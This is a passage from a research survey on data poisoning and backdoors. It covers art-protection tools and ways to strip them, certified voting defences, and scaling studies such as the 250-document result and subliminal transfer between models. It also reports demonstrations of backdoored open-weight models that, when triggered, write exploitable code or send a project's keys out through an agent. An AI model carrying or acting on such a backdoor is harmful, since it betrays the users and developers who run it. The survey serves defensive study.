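The same Chicago laboratory later made tools for artists. Glaze, free since March 2023, alters a picture so that an image generator trained on it fails to learn the artist's style. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presented a more aggressive tool. Its pictures seem to match their captions but resemble something else to a model, so a generator trained on enough of them draws the wrong thing when asked for that subject. By June 2025 people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025).

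The developers of Glaze and Nightshade never promised permanent protection. *Glaze* (2023) acknowledges that anyone can still copy a style from works collected before the tool existed, and it describes future-proofing as an inherent challenge. Shawn Shan, who led the work on Nightshade, also said in an interview for The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023) that it comes too late for images companies have already collected. The computer scientist Gautam Kamath said in Scientific American, "These are not future-proof tools."

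Methods for removing the alterations soon followed. IMPRESS appeared in 2023, and Glaze's developers discussed it with its inventors before publishing *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023). *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, June 2024) posed a more serious challenge. Two of these researchers had also worked on the facial recognition study. The team's "noisy upscaling" method adds a lot of random noise to a picture and then uses an image model to repair the damage, which replaces many of the altered pixels. In a study with human judges, they found that simple methods of this kind got past Glaze and similar tools. They also repeated the argument that an update can't help pictures someone has already downloaded.

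Glaze's developers tested the method and confirmed that it significantly weakened version 1's protection and had some effect on version 2.0. They said it often spoils the picture too, especially faces and heavily textured art, but that styles with flat colours are more vulnerable to it. They released version 2.1 to resist it. They rejected the idea that imperfect protection is worse than none, and compared Glaze to antivirus scanners and spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes beat them. They wrote that artists would update their tools and treat their pictures again.

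The comparison with spam filters is weak for pictures that companies have already collected. A spam filter acts after a message arrives, so an update applies to every later message. Glaze acts before anyone collects the picture, and an artist who treats a picture again can replace the copy on their own website but not the copy in a company's dataset. The developers' reply is stronger for new work. An artist who posts something today benefits if nobody removes the alteration for a few years, and a company may not bother to remove it at all.

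Removal methods kept up with the update. *GLEAN* (2024), which appeared three months later, trained a model to undo version 2.1's alterations and reported promising results. In August 2025, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) attacked the art tools the way the adaptive trainer had attacked Fawkes, using the public tools to produce many altered pictures and training a model to recognise and remove the alterations. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, flagged no clean ones, and also worked on Glaze. By November 2026, Glaze's download page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offered version 2.2, but the latest change it listed as a response to an attack was in version 2.1.

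Shan and colleagues pointed out that Nightshade still serves its purpose if a company finds the poisoned pictures and throws them away, because the artist's work stays out of the model. If the company cleans the pictures instead, it can train on them, and the artist loses that benefit.

### Where the argument from timing applies

The retroactive defence works only if old data stays useful, as it does for faces and largely does for an artist's style. A language model trained only on text from before some date would lack information about later events and software. Its developer could rely on old text for most subjects and examine newer text more strictly, but would still need some newer text. The old text also has to be clean, or at least contain only poison that the new training method resists.

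Attackers can also keep posting altered photos. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) proposed that volunteers post decoys, which are photos altered so that a recognition model confuses them with the person the volunteers want to protect. Enough decoys crowd out the clean photos that a company already has. If the volunteers knew the company's model, two to four decoys per clean photo were enough. Without that knowledge they needed more decoys and stronger alterations, but in some settings they still cut the identification rate of Microsoft's face service to below 10%. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reply that a company can limit itself to photos from before the first such tools appeared. That works against people whose photos were already online, but not against those who posted their first pictures later.

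Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, applies the idea of continuous publication to language models. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead AI companies' crawlers to a constantly renewed supply of faulty code. A company that wants its model to know current programming tools can't ignore all recent code. But because the supply is open, the company can also collect plenty of samples to train a filter, and Landymore notes that companies may be able to sift the poison out easily.

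The number of models that the poison has to work on matters even more. Someone hiding from facial recognition fails as soon as one company builds a model that recognises them, while someone planting a backdoor may need it to work in only one released model. For illustration, suppose ten models come out over several years and the poison's chance of working on each is independent of the others. Poison with an 80% chance on each model has only an 11% chance of working on all ten, but even a 20% chance on each gives an 89% chance of working on at least one. In reality developers share methods, so the gap would be smaller, but it would still favour the attacker who needs only one success. If anyone can download the affected model, copies of it will also stay in use after its developer finds a better training method.

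Finally, waiting for better models helps a trainer only if the improvements weaken the poison. Fawkes is meant to stop a model from recognising a face, and developers of face models work hard to make them recognise faces in blurred, badly lit or altered pictures. A backdoor doesn't interfere with anything the developer wants the model to do, and better models may learn it more easily. Waiting for larger models would have made Hu and colleagues' attack more effective. An attacker who plants a backdoor in secret also doesn't release a public program that an adaptive trainer could study.

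### Training many models and taking a vote

A developer would be safer with a training method that limits the effect of any poison, including kinds nobody has seen. A certified defence is a training method with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave the first certified defence against attackers who may add or remove any examples.

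The method divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote on every new input. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on its contents. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and used the remainder after division by k. An added example therefore changes only one part and can influence only one vote. Training also has to be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model.

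Say 51 models vote on a photo, 36 for "dog" and 15 for "cat". Each poisoned example can at worst turn one "dog" vote into a "cat" vote, which shrinks the lead of 21 by two. After ten such changes the vote is 26 to 25, and the answer is still "dog". In general, if the winning answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the number of additions or removals that cannot change the answer is

(v₁ − v₂) / 2, rounded down

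with a small correction for ties. The proof makes no assumption about what the poisoned examples look like, so cleverer design cannot get an attacker past this number. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of changes for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

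| Dataset | Training images | Models | Changes tolerated | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |

With k models the guarantee can never exceed k/2 changes, so a developer wants many models. But with more models, each gets less data, and on the harder datasets the individual models became so poor that the guarantee shrank. The nine changes guaranteed on CIFAR-10 are also very few. Attackers in the common test of Schwarzschild and colleagues could alter 500 of its images, which would count as 1,000 changes. The guarantee is only a lower limit, though, so the vote may well survive larger attacks.

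The results were much better when Levine and Feizi assumed that the attacker could change only the labels. All the models could then safely learn from every image without its label, and needed labelled examples only to name what they had learned. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.02% accurate and tolerated 392 changed labels. Each model had only about 50 labelled images but was right 75.83% of the time on its own, compared with 23.20% for models that learned only from their own part of the data.

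*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee extends to backdoors only if the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. Most triggers would meet this condition, since a model trained without them does not learn to respond to them. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) presents a refinement called Finite Aggregation, which uses each example in several models according to a plan and obtains better guarantees.

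### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The contrast between the two CIFAR-10 results suggests that resistance to poison depends on how few examples a model needs. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a general version of this idea in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. For a given input, n is the smallest number of clean examples from which the best learning method can reliably get it right. If the developer has N examples, some of them possibly poisoned, the conjecture is that even the best defence can tolerate only N/n poisoned ones, up to an unspecified constant factor.

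If a learner needs at least n examples and an attacker poisons N/n of the N available, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average. The learner therefore can't count on having enough clean data to learn from.

This is an upper limit on what any defence can achieve, and voting comes within a constant factor of it if the developer has the most sample-efficient learner. The developer makes each part just large enough to learn from, which gives N/n models. If the margin is the share of models voting for the right answer minus the share voting for the runner-up, the vote tolerates roughly

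(margin / 2) × (N / n)

changes. Suppose a developer has a million examples and a learner that needs 10,000, so there are 100 models. If 80 vote for the right answer and 20 for the same wrong one, the margin is 0.6 and the vote tolerates about 30 poisoned examples. A better learner reaches the same margin with only 1,000 examples. The developer can then train 1,000 models, and the vote tolerates about 300.

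Wang and colleagues tested this by training the models in the vote with a better form of data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the models matched their earlier accuracy with half the data, and the vote tolerated about twice as many changes. On traffic signs, they needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the vote tolerated more than three times as many changes.

This can be true even if better learners pick up poison more easily, because the two claims concern different ways of training. A single model trained on all the data may learn a backdoor from fewer examples as it improves. When many models train on separate parts of the data and vote, each poisoned example reaches only one of them, however readily that model learns from it. Better learning lets the developer divide the data more finely, so each poisoned example can affect a smaller share of the votes. Developers get this benefit only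 if they train this way.

Growth in the data has a similar effect. If n stays the same and N grows tenfold, the vote tolerates ten times as many poisoned examples. The near-constant number of poisoned documents that was enough for Souly and colleagues would therefore eventually fail against a vote. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think attacks could fall behind, because it doesn't depend on anyone discovering the attack.

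The guarantee for the vote is proved, but the claim that no defence can do much better is still a conjecture in general. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks. In the first, every input belongs to its own class, and the learner has to find out which label goes with which input. In the second, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise each answer. In the third, each class is a round cloud of points, with the same spread as the others but a different centre. They also proved a more general result that supports the conjecture. If the data from two possible versions of the world would differ by 1%, a learner needs on the order of 100 examples to tell them apart, and an attacker who can change about 1% of the data can make one look exactly like the other.

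Real attackers are probably weaker than the one in the conjecture, who knows how the clean data are distributed and can delete examples as well as add them. Someone who posts web pages can't delete a competitor's pages from a dataset. The conjecture also concerns one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that it may overestimate how much an attack can lower a model's overall accuracy, since poison that causes an error on one input may have no effect on another.

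### What voting would cost a language model

Levine and Feizi, like Wang and colleagues, worked with small images, and their method would be hard to use for a large language model. A model with 100 billion parameters would need 2 trillion training tokens at the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the developer would have to split those tokens among about 500 models, even if the models all agreed. Each would have 4 billion tokens, enough at the same ratio for a model of 200 million parameters. Training all 500 would take about one five-hundredth of the computation needed for the single large model, but they would be far less capable. If the developer kept every model at 100 billion parameters, training them would take as much computation as training the single model, each answer would take 500 times as much, and every model would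 still have too little data for its size.

Voting would work worst for rare knowledge. If only 20 documents in the dataset mention some fact, at most 20 of the 500 models can learn it, and the rest have to guess. An attacker could then outvote the models that learned it by adding a few dozen false documents. The conjecture also suggests this, because when only a few documents mention a fact, a learner needs a very large sample to see even one of them. Voting should work better against backdoors, since almost all of the data teaches a model its normal behaviour and only the attacker's documents teach it to respond to the trigger.

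Voting is also harder for open-ended writing than for a choice between "dog" and "cat", because models can express the same answer in different words. The models could vote on each token in turn, but then the guarantee would apply to one token at a time and might fail at any point in a long answer.

The developer could use less compute by pretraining one model on all the data and using separate parts of the data only to fine-tune each voter. A pretrained model can learn many tasks from a few hundred examples, so the developer could create many voters. Each voter might be stored as a small addition to the shared model instead of a full copy, which would save storage. However, the developer would have to trust the pretraining data, because a backdoor planted there would be present in every voter.

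## The case that attacks need not become sophisticated

Most poisoning research studies clever attackers, and certified defences are meant to hold against the cleverest possible one. People who take the third position doubt that real attackers will go to such trouble. They expect attackers to use the easiest method that works and to design better poison only when crude poison fails. The danger could grow even if the poison stays crude, because models learn more from a few examples and people let them do more.

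### What an attack costs and what it gains

Apruzzese and colleagues made the general argument in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022), which compares academic research on attacking machine learning with what companies see in practice. Many academic attacks calculate precise changes to an input, but the real attackers in the paper's case studies used simple tricks. Some got phishing pages past an image-based detector by cropping or blurring copied logos. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to consider an attacker's costs when deciding which threats to study.

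The phishing example applies only partly to poisoning. A phisher changes what a finished model sees and soon finds out whether the page got past it. Someone who poisons web pages may wait a year for the result of a single attempt, and so has reason to prepare more carefully.

Suppose a successful attack is worth V to the attacker. A better design that raises the chance of success from p₁ to p₂ pays only if

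(p₂ − p₁) × V > the extra cost of the design

Suppose a successful attack is worth $10,000, and crude poison costs $100 and works half the time. The attacker expects to gain $4,900. A redesign that works 70% of the time but costs another $3,000 lowers the expected gain to $3,900, so the attacker keeps the crude version. If a new filter then cuts the crude version's chance of success to 5%, its expected gain falls to $400, and the redesign becomes worthwhile if it still works against the filter. This hypothetical example shows why crude attacks may reflect weak defences more than a lack of skill among attackers. It also shows how AI systems that design poison cheaply could make sophisticated attacks common even if defences never improved.

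Attackers can also use methods that involve no poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could plant a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. Attackers can also use ordinary malware, which doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

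### What has happened outside the laboratory

Outsiders have changed the behaviour of a working model through its training data in very few documented cases, and even the best-known one is doubtful. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, within a day of its launch because users had got it to post abuse. Users could tell Tay to repeat their words, so it is unclear how much of the abuse it had learned.

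Poisoning attempts are easier to document than their effects. Elie Bursztein, a security researcher at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's spam filter, using many accounts to report huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. This was data poisoning in the strict sense, and it required no mathematics.

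Activists have made the most public attempts to poison generative models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing online movement that wants to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. Poison Fountain, which supplies faulty code, has the same aim, and taking part takes as little effort as using Nightshade. But counts of downloads or participating websites measure only effort, and nobody has publicly shown that Poison Fountain or Nightshade has damaged a commercial model.

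Crude poisoning is also poorly suited to the activists' goal. As with the word "meeting" in the spam example, faulty code has to outweigh a great deal of good code, and routine tests can reveal the damage. An attack that ties a behaviour to a rare trigger avoids both problems.

People sometimes mistake the manipulation of a chatbot's web search for data poisoning. A chatbot with web search reads pages while it composes an answer, so a false page can change the answer on the day it goes up. The model's parameters stay the same, and the effect ends when the page disappears or the user turns search off. A poisoned model would keep repeating the falsehood without search. Unless someone has tested the chatbot with search off, its repetition of a planted claim is poor evidence of data poisoning. For an attacker who wants false answers now, targeting search is also quicker than waiting for the next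 model. The same page could still end up in later training data, so an attacker may achieve both with little effort.

### Demonstrations on open-weight models

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer who also works for the software-security company Semgrep, put a backdoor in an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. It took her about an hour and cost less than $100, as Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

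*Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026) gives more detail and links to Paxton-Fear's post on X. As a harmless test, Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned a model to write code in a different style, and the model kept the new style even when told to go back to the old one. Paxton-Fear then used ten training examples to teach a model to write code with a security hole that could let an outsider run commands. The model did so regularly, including on unfamiliar subjects. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to change than small ones.

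Fendley and colleagues would classify this as model poisoning because Paxton-Fear ran the training. The effect of ten examples in a fine-tuning run that the attacker controls is weak evidence of what ten web pages would do among trillions of tokens. The $100 also excludes the cost of getting anyone to use the altered model.

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, from October 2026, points out that many people download "abliterated" models, which someone has edited to stop them refusing requests, without checking what else has changed. The company built a backdoored model with 7 billion parameters and ran it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model sent out the project's passwords and keys.

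Others have had similar results. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, published in early 2025 by the developer sshh12, describes training a model over a weekend to insert backdoors into some of the code it wrote. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada put a backdoor into five open-weight models of different designs, which otherwise behaved normally. According to Antipov, David Kaplan, who leads AI security research at Origin, made a model that stole data through an email tool when it worked on drug development.

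*The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that such a backdoor matters more than it used to because agents built on a model have tools. Companies often run a foreign model on their own computers and assume that this keeps their data safe, but an agent's tools let the model do harm from inside the company. As people give agents more access, the same crude backdoor becomes more dangerous with no further work by the attacker.

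In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft extend the warning to shared training data. They discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. An attacker who poisons a dataset only has to get the victim to download it, because the victim does the training.

Several of these demonstrations come from companies that sell security products, which benefit when a threat looks serious. Still, the companies used different models and methods, and sshh12 published the full code. The demonstrations are good evidence that an attacker who controls fine-tuning needs little money or skill, but much weaker evidence about attackers who can only post text and hope a developer collects it.

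### Harder goals may need better design

Critics of the third position reply that crude poison works mainly for simple goals. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to make models produce gibberish. But Expert Insights' *It's Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* quotes Anthropic as saying that it is unclear whether more complex behaviours follow the same pattern, and that earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors in code or get around safety guardrails. Hu and colleagues did get models to run harmful commands, though the design of their documents affected how often this worked.

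Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of design directly in *PoisonForge*. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples from another task. In the main experiments, that task was to write a poem from a title, and the attacker wanted the poems to mention a chosen word or name, such as a year or country. This attack has no separate trigger, because any request for such a poem sets off the behaviour.

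A poem counted as a success if an automatic text search found the chosen word in it. The average success rate was 26.0% when each poisoned poem contained the word once and 57.7% when each contained it five times. The number of poisoned poems was the same in both cases, so studies that report only the number of poisoned examples would miss this difference.

But repeating a word takes little sophistication. It could count as a larger dose of poison in the same number of documents, like the longer web page that Anthropic mentions. The result supports the claim that composition matters, but it also suggests that an attacker can improve the composition without special skill. An existing language model, GPT-4o, wrote the poisoned poems, and one fine-tuning run took about half an hour on one graphics processor, so an attacker could try many versions.

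The developer's choices mattered at least as much as the attacker's. The averages below come from different sets of runs, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| What changed | Who decides | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen word appears once or five times in each poisoned poem | Attacker | 26.0% or 57.7% |
| Training adjusts all parameters or only a small added set | Developer | 4.7% or 43.1% |
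| Model learns from instructions and responses, or from responses only | Developer | 17.7% or 38.6% |

The second row probably overstates the protection. When Sun and colleagues adjusted all the parameters, they set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, ten times lower. The models may therefore have learned less from each example, though they scored about as well on general tests.

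The set-up also favoured the attacker because the clean data contained no examples of the poem task, so nothing in it contradicted the poisoned examples, just as no clean email contained the botanical term in the spam example. A developer who fine-tuned on a few hundred clean poems would probably have been much harder to attack.

Success also depended on the attacker's goal. When the attacker wanted any year from a long list, the average success rate was 77.9%. The ten poisoned poems contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, so they had evidently learned a general rule from very little poison. When the attacker wanted any name from a list of people, the rate fell to 12.7%, and the models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen. Across all designs, the average rate was 38.8% for poems, but 22.0% and 12.3% for two other writing tasks whose instructions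 left the model less freedom.

These results fit the idea that a model's ability to learn well makes crude poisoning effective, but they don't suggest that larger models are easier targets. Sun and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and the attack's success. Paxton-Fear's experience was different, but the two tests differ in too many ways to tell why.

Hiding a backdoor may also take more design than getting it to work. The blog post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* compared models with simple fine-tuned backdoors to models fine-tuned on clean data. Their scores hardly differed on three common benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the backdoored models' scores differed by between −7.5 and +10 points. A developer with a clean model for comparison might notice such a difference, but someone who downloads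 a single model from the internet would not have that reference.

### Why few attacks are known

The newsletter *Tech extra the model you downloaded* reports that there is no public evidence of a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model, although these are among the most downloaded models in the world. People who argue that attacks need not become sophisticated can take this lack of evidence as a sign that sophisticated attacks are rare. The strength of that sign depends on how likely anyone would be to find a backdoor if one existed.

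Suppose attackers had planted 20 backdoors, and each had a 50% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 would stay secret is about one in a million, so hearing of none would be strong evidence that there weren't 20. If each had only a 5% chance of becoming public, all 20 would stay secret 36% of the time, and hearing of none would be weak evidence.

The real chance is probably closer to the lower figure. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that the industry has no tools that reliably detect tampering or backdoors in models. Detection is improving, however. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies several properties of backdoors that could form the basis of a practical scanner, and the company's later work found that frontier agents can spot suspicious edits to a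 model's parameters. If a wide search with such tools found nothing, that would be better evidence than the current lack of reports, but it would still be weak evidence about backdoors unlike those researchers had used to test the tools.

An attacker also gains little from a backdoor without triggering it, and triggering it risks discovery, since stolen passwords or strange commands might lead an investigator back to the model. But coding models also write insecure code by accident, so a planted security hole can pass for an ordinary mistake. The lack of reported attacks is therefore fairly good evidence against backdoors that attackers use often and conspicuously, but poor evidence against those that are dormant or imitate common errors.

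The known attempts are also a biased sample. Activists announce their campaigns, and Google could see a flood of false spam reports, but a careful attacker avoids both publicity and volume. Most attempts on the public record are crude, so we know that some attackers find crude attacks worth trying, but we can't tell what share of all attacks are crude.

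## Whether larger models need more poison or less

Crude poison will remain a threat only if it keeps working as models grow. Larger models learn more from each example, which helps the attacker, but developers also train them on more clean data, which may dilute the poison. Most early experiments varied the size of the model but not the amount of data.

### Larger models trained on the same data

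Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters to follow written instructions. They used ten datasets of about 500 examples each and put 100 poisoned examples into five of them, aiming to make the models judge any text that mentioned a chosen name as positive. On 13 tasks that the models had not trained on, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged nearly all the negative texts that contained the name, more than twice the share of the smallest model. The largest model did about the same as the middle one, probably because there was little room left to do worse. The larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate.

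A more ambitious attack gave the opposite result. Wan and colleagues tried to make the models fail at any task, such as translating or summarising, whenever the text contained the trigger. Average scores fell by 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 for the largest. The researchers suggest that larger models more readily apply what they learn from one task to others, which would explain why the first attack worked better on larger models but not why this one worked less well on them.

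The second attack's effect also depended heavily on how the poison was distributed across training tasks. When 756 poisoned examples were concentrated in two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost on the same altered texts. When the same number were spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. The poison count and rate were the same in both cases, so neither is enough to fully predict an attack's effect.

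Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested the effect of size on 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. The poison taught one of three behaviours: answering harmful requests, speaking ill of a politician, or writing insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning. They then fitted the formula

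learned score = series effect + poison-rate effect + b × log(number of parameters)

The table gives the results after five passes through the data. A positive b means that larger models learned more from the same poison. The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference. The last column assumes natural logarithms.

| Behaviour | b | p-value | Extra score for a model ten times larger |
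|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Speaking ill of a politician | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

The trend for insecure code, the only one of the three behaviours with a trigger, was too weak to rule out chance. In Google's Gemma-2 series, larger versions seemed to learn less from the poison, not more. One exception among eight series could be chance, so Bowen and colleagues corrected for having picked it out after seeing the results. The corrected probability of a real reversal was 96% for harmful requests and over 99.9% for the politician, but only 64% for insecure code. The smallest version was easier to poison than other models of its size, which may explain the reversal. Another possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a larger one. Across the other seven series, the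 trend was statistically significant for all three behaviours.

The usual explanation for the trend is that larger models learn more from each example. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning may strip safety training from larger models more easily. The sentiment attack of Wan and colleagues didn't have to overcome refusals and still worked better on larger models, which favours the first explanation. But the trend holds only on average. Sun and colleagues found no link between model size and the success of their poisoned poems. Hu and colleagues found larger models much easier to poison after post-training, but one of their tests right after pretraining did not show this.

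These experiments used the same amount of data for every model in a comparison. They show that larger models often learn more from the same dose of poison, but in practice a developer training a larger model would also add clean data.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times per amount with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

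Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data. After training, they gave each model 300 ordinary prompts, with and without the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, far above the researchers' threshold of 50.

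A poisoned document had about 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The smallest model had 600 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up about 0.0035% of its training data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 420,000 | 0.0035% |
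| 2 billion | 40 billion | 420,000 | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 420,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on almost 22 times as much text as the smallest, but both learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents. If the largest model had needed the same proportion of poisoned documents as the smallest, the attacker would have needed about 5,400. The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after encountering similar numbers of poisoned documents.

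In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published versions from many stages of its training. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and runs with different rates had similar success once they had seen the same number of poisoned examples. They also started the poisoning at three different stages, from about a quarter of the way through the original training to almost the end. Four batches of pure poison were enough each time, however much clean text the model had already read. (A batch is the group of examples that the algorithm processes before it adjusts the parameters.)

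The way poisoned examples were spread across batches also mattered. When the researchers packed many into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model has to be adjusted a certain number of times to learn the behaviour, and each batch produces only one adjustment, however many poisoned examples it contains. Poisoned web pages would probably end up in different batches anyway.

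Fine-tuning produced the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. As they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than the amount of clean data. They repeated this on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In an attack that made the model switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The learning rate made a bigger difference than dataset size. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

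To describe how weak the effect of dataset size was, the researchers searched for a simple formula that fitted the results. For Llama, with n examples in total and β poisoned ones, they found

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. A dataset of 10 million would raise the number to 36. The required number grows very slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same results, so the figure for 10 million is only an illustration, since it is far outside the range they tested.

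### How far the 250-document result reaches

The 72 models show that attackers need between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, but not that the number is exactly constant. It could have doubled from 110 for the smallest model to 220 for the largest and produced the same pattern of successes and failures. Even if the number doubled with every 22-fold increase in data, an attacker would need only about 620 documents to poison a model trained on 26 trillion tokens, 100 times as many as the largest one here.

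Because the model and the data mostly grew together, two opposite effects may have cancelled out: more clean data diluted the poison, while larger models learned faster. The extra runs with half and double the data help separate these effects. Varying the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size made little difference, so dilution seems to have had a weak effect. But these runs covered only the two smaller models and a much narrower range than the 22-fold growth in the main comparison.

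Gibberish is also an easy goal, because any nonsense counts as success and the model only has to stop writing sensibly. Switching languages and complying with harmful requests are harder, and the number of poisoned examples mattered most there too. However, the researchers tested those behaviours only by continuing to train an existing model or by fine-tuning one.

Souly and colleagues also did not put any of the 72 models through post-training. When they gave some of their other poisoned models a simulated form of safety training, the attack's success rate fell sharply. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to putting a simple backdoor into a pretrained model, and a backdoor in a finished assistant may require more.

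### When the proportion of poison matters

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found the opposite pattern with a subtler attack. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a chosen target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary prompts. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. A "student" model trained on the remaining answers still favoured the target. They measured this by asking the student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, country or leader and counting how often it named the target.

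They trained one student, Google's Gemma-3, on different mixtures of poisoned and clean answers. A mixture with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 had as much effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Both were 40% poison, and the extra poisoned answers did not increase the effect because the clean data had doubled too. The poison worked better when the prompts were more open-ended. With 5,000 poisoned answers, the student named the target more than half the time if the prompts were very open-ended, but less than 20% of the time if they were moderately open-ended. An open-ended prompt probably gives the teacher more room to express its preference in ways that a filter misses.

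Larger student models were still easier to influence when the data stayed the same. Draganov and colleagues made datasets that favoured 30 public figures and trained Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on them. The attack worked for more of the figures as the models grew. A larger model can therefore be more sensitive to a given mixture of poisoned and clean data. If a developer increased both model size and the amount of clean data, the larger model could strengthen the attack while the extra clean data diluted the poison.

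Under some conditions, adding clean data makes poison stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) names this effect after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy strengthens it. In the main experiment, a teacher model instructed to speak German wrote lists of numbers, with no German words, for users with a particular first name. A student model, the open-weight Qwen3-8B, never answered in German after training on 5,000 of these lists. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the teacher had written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. With these added to its training data, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the first name, and never when it didn't.

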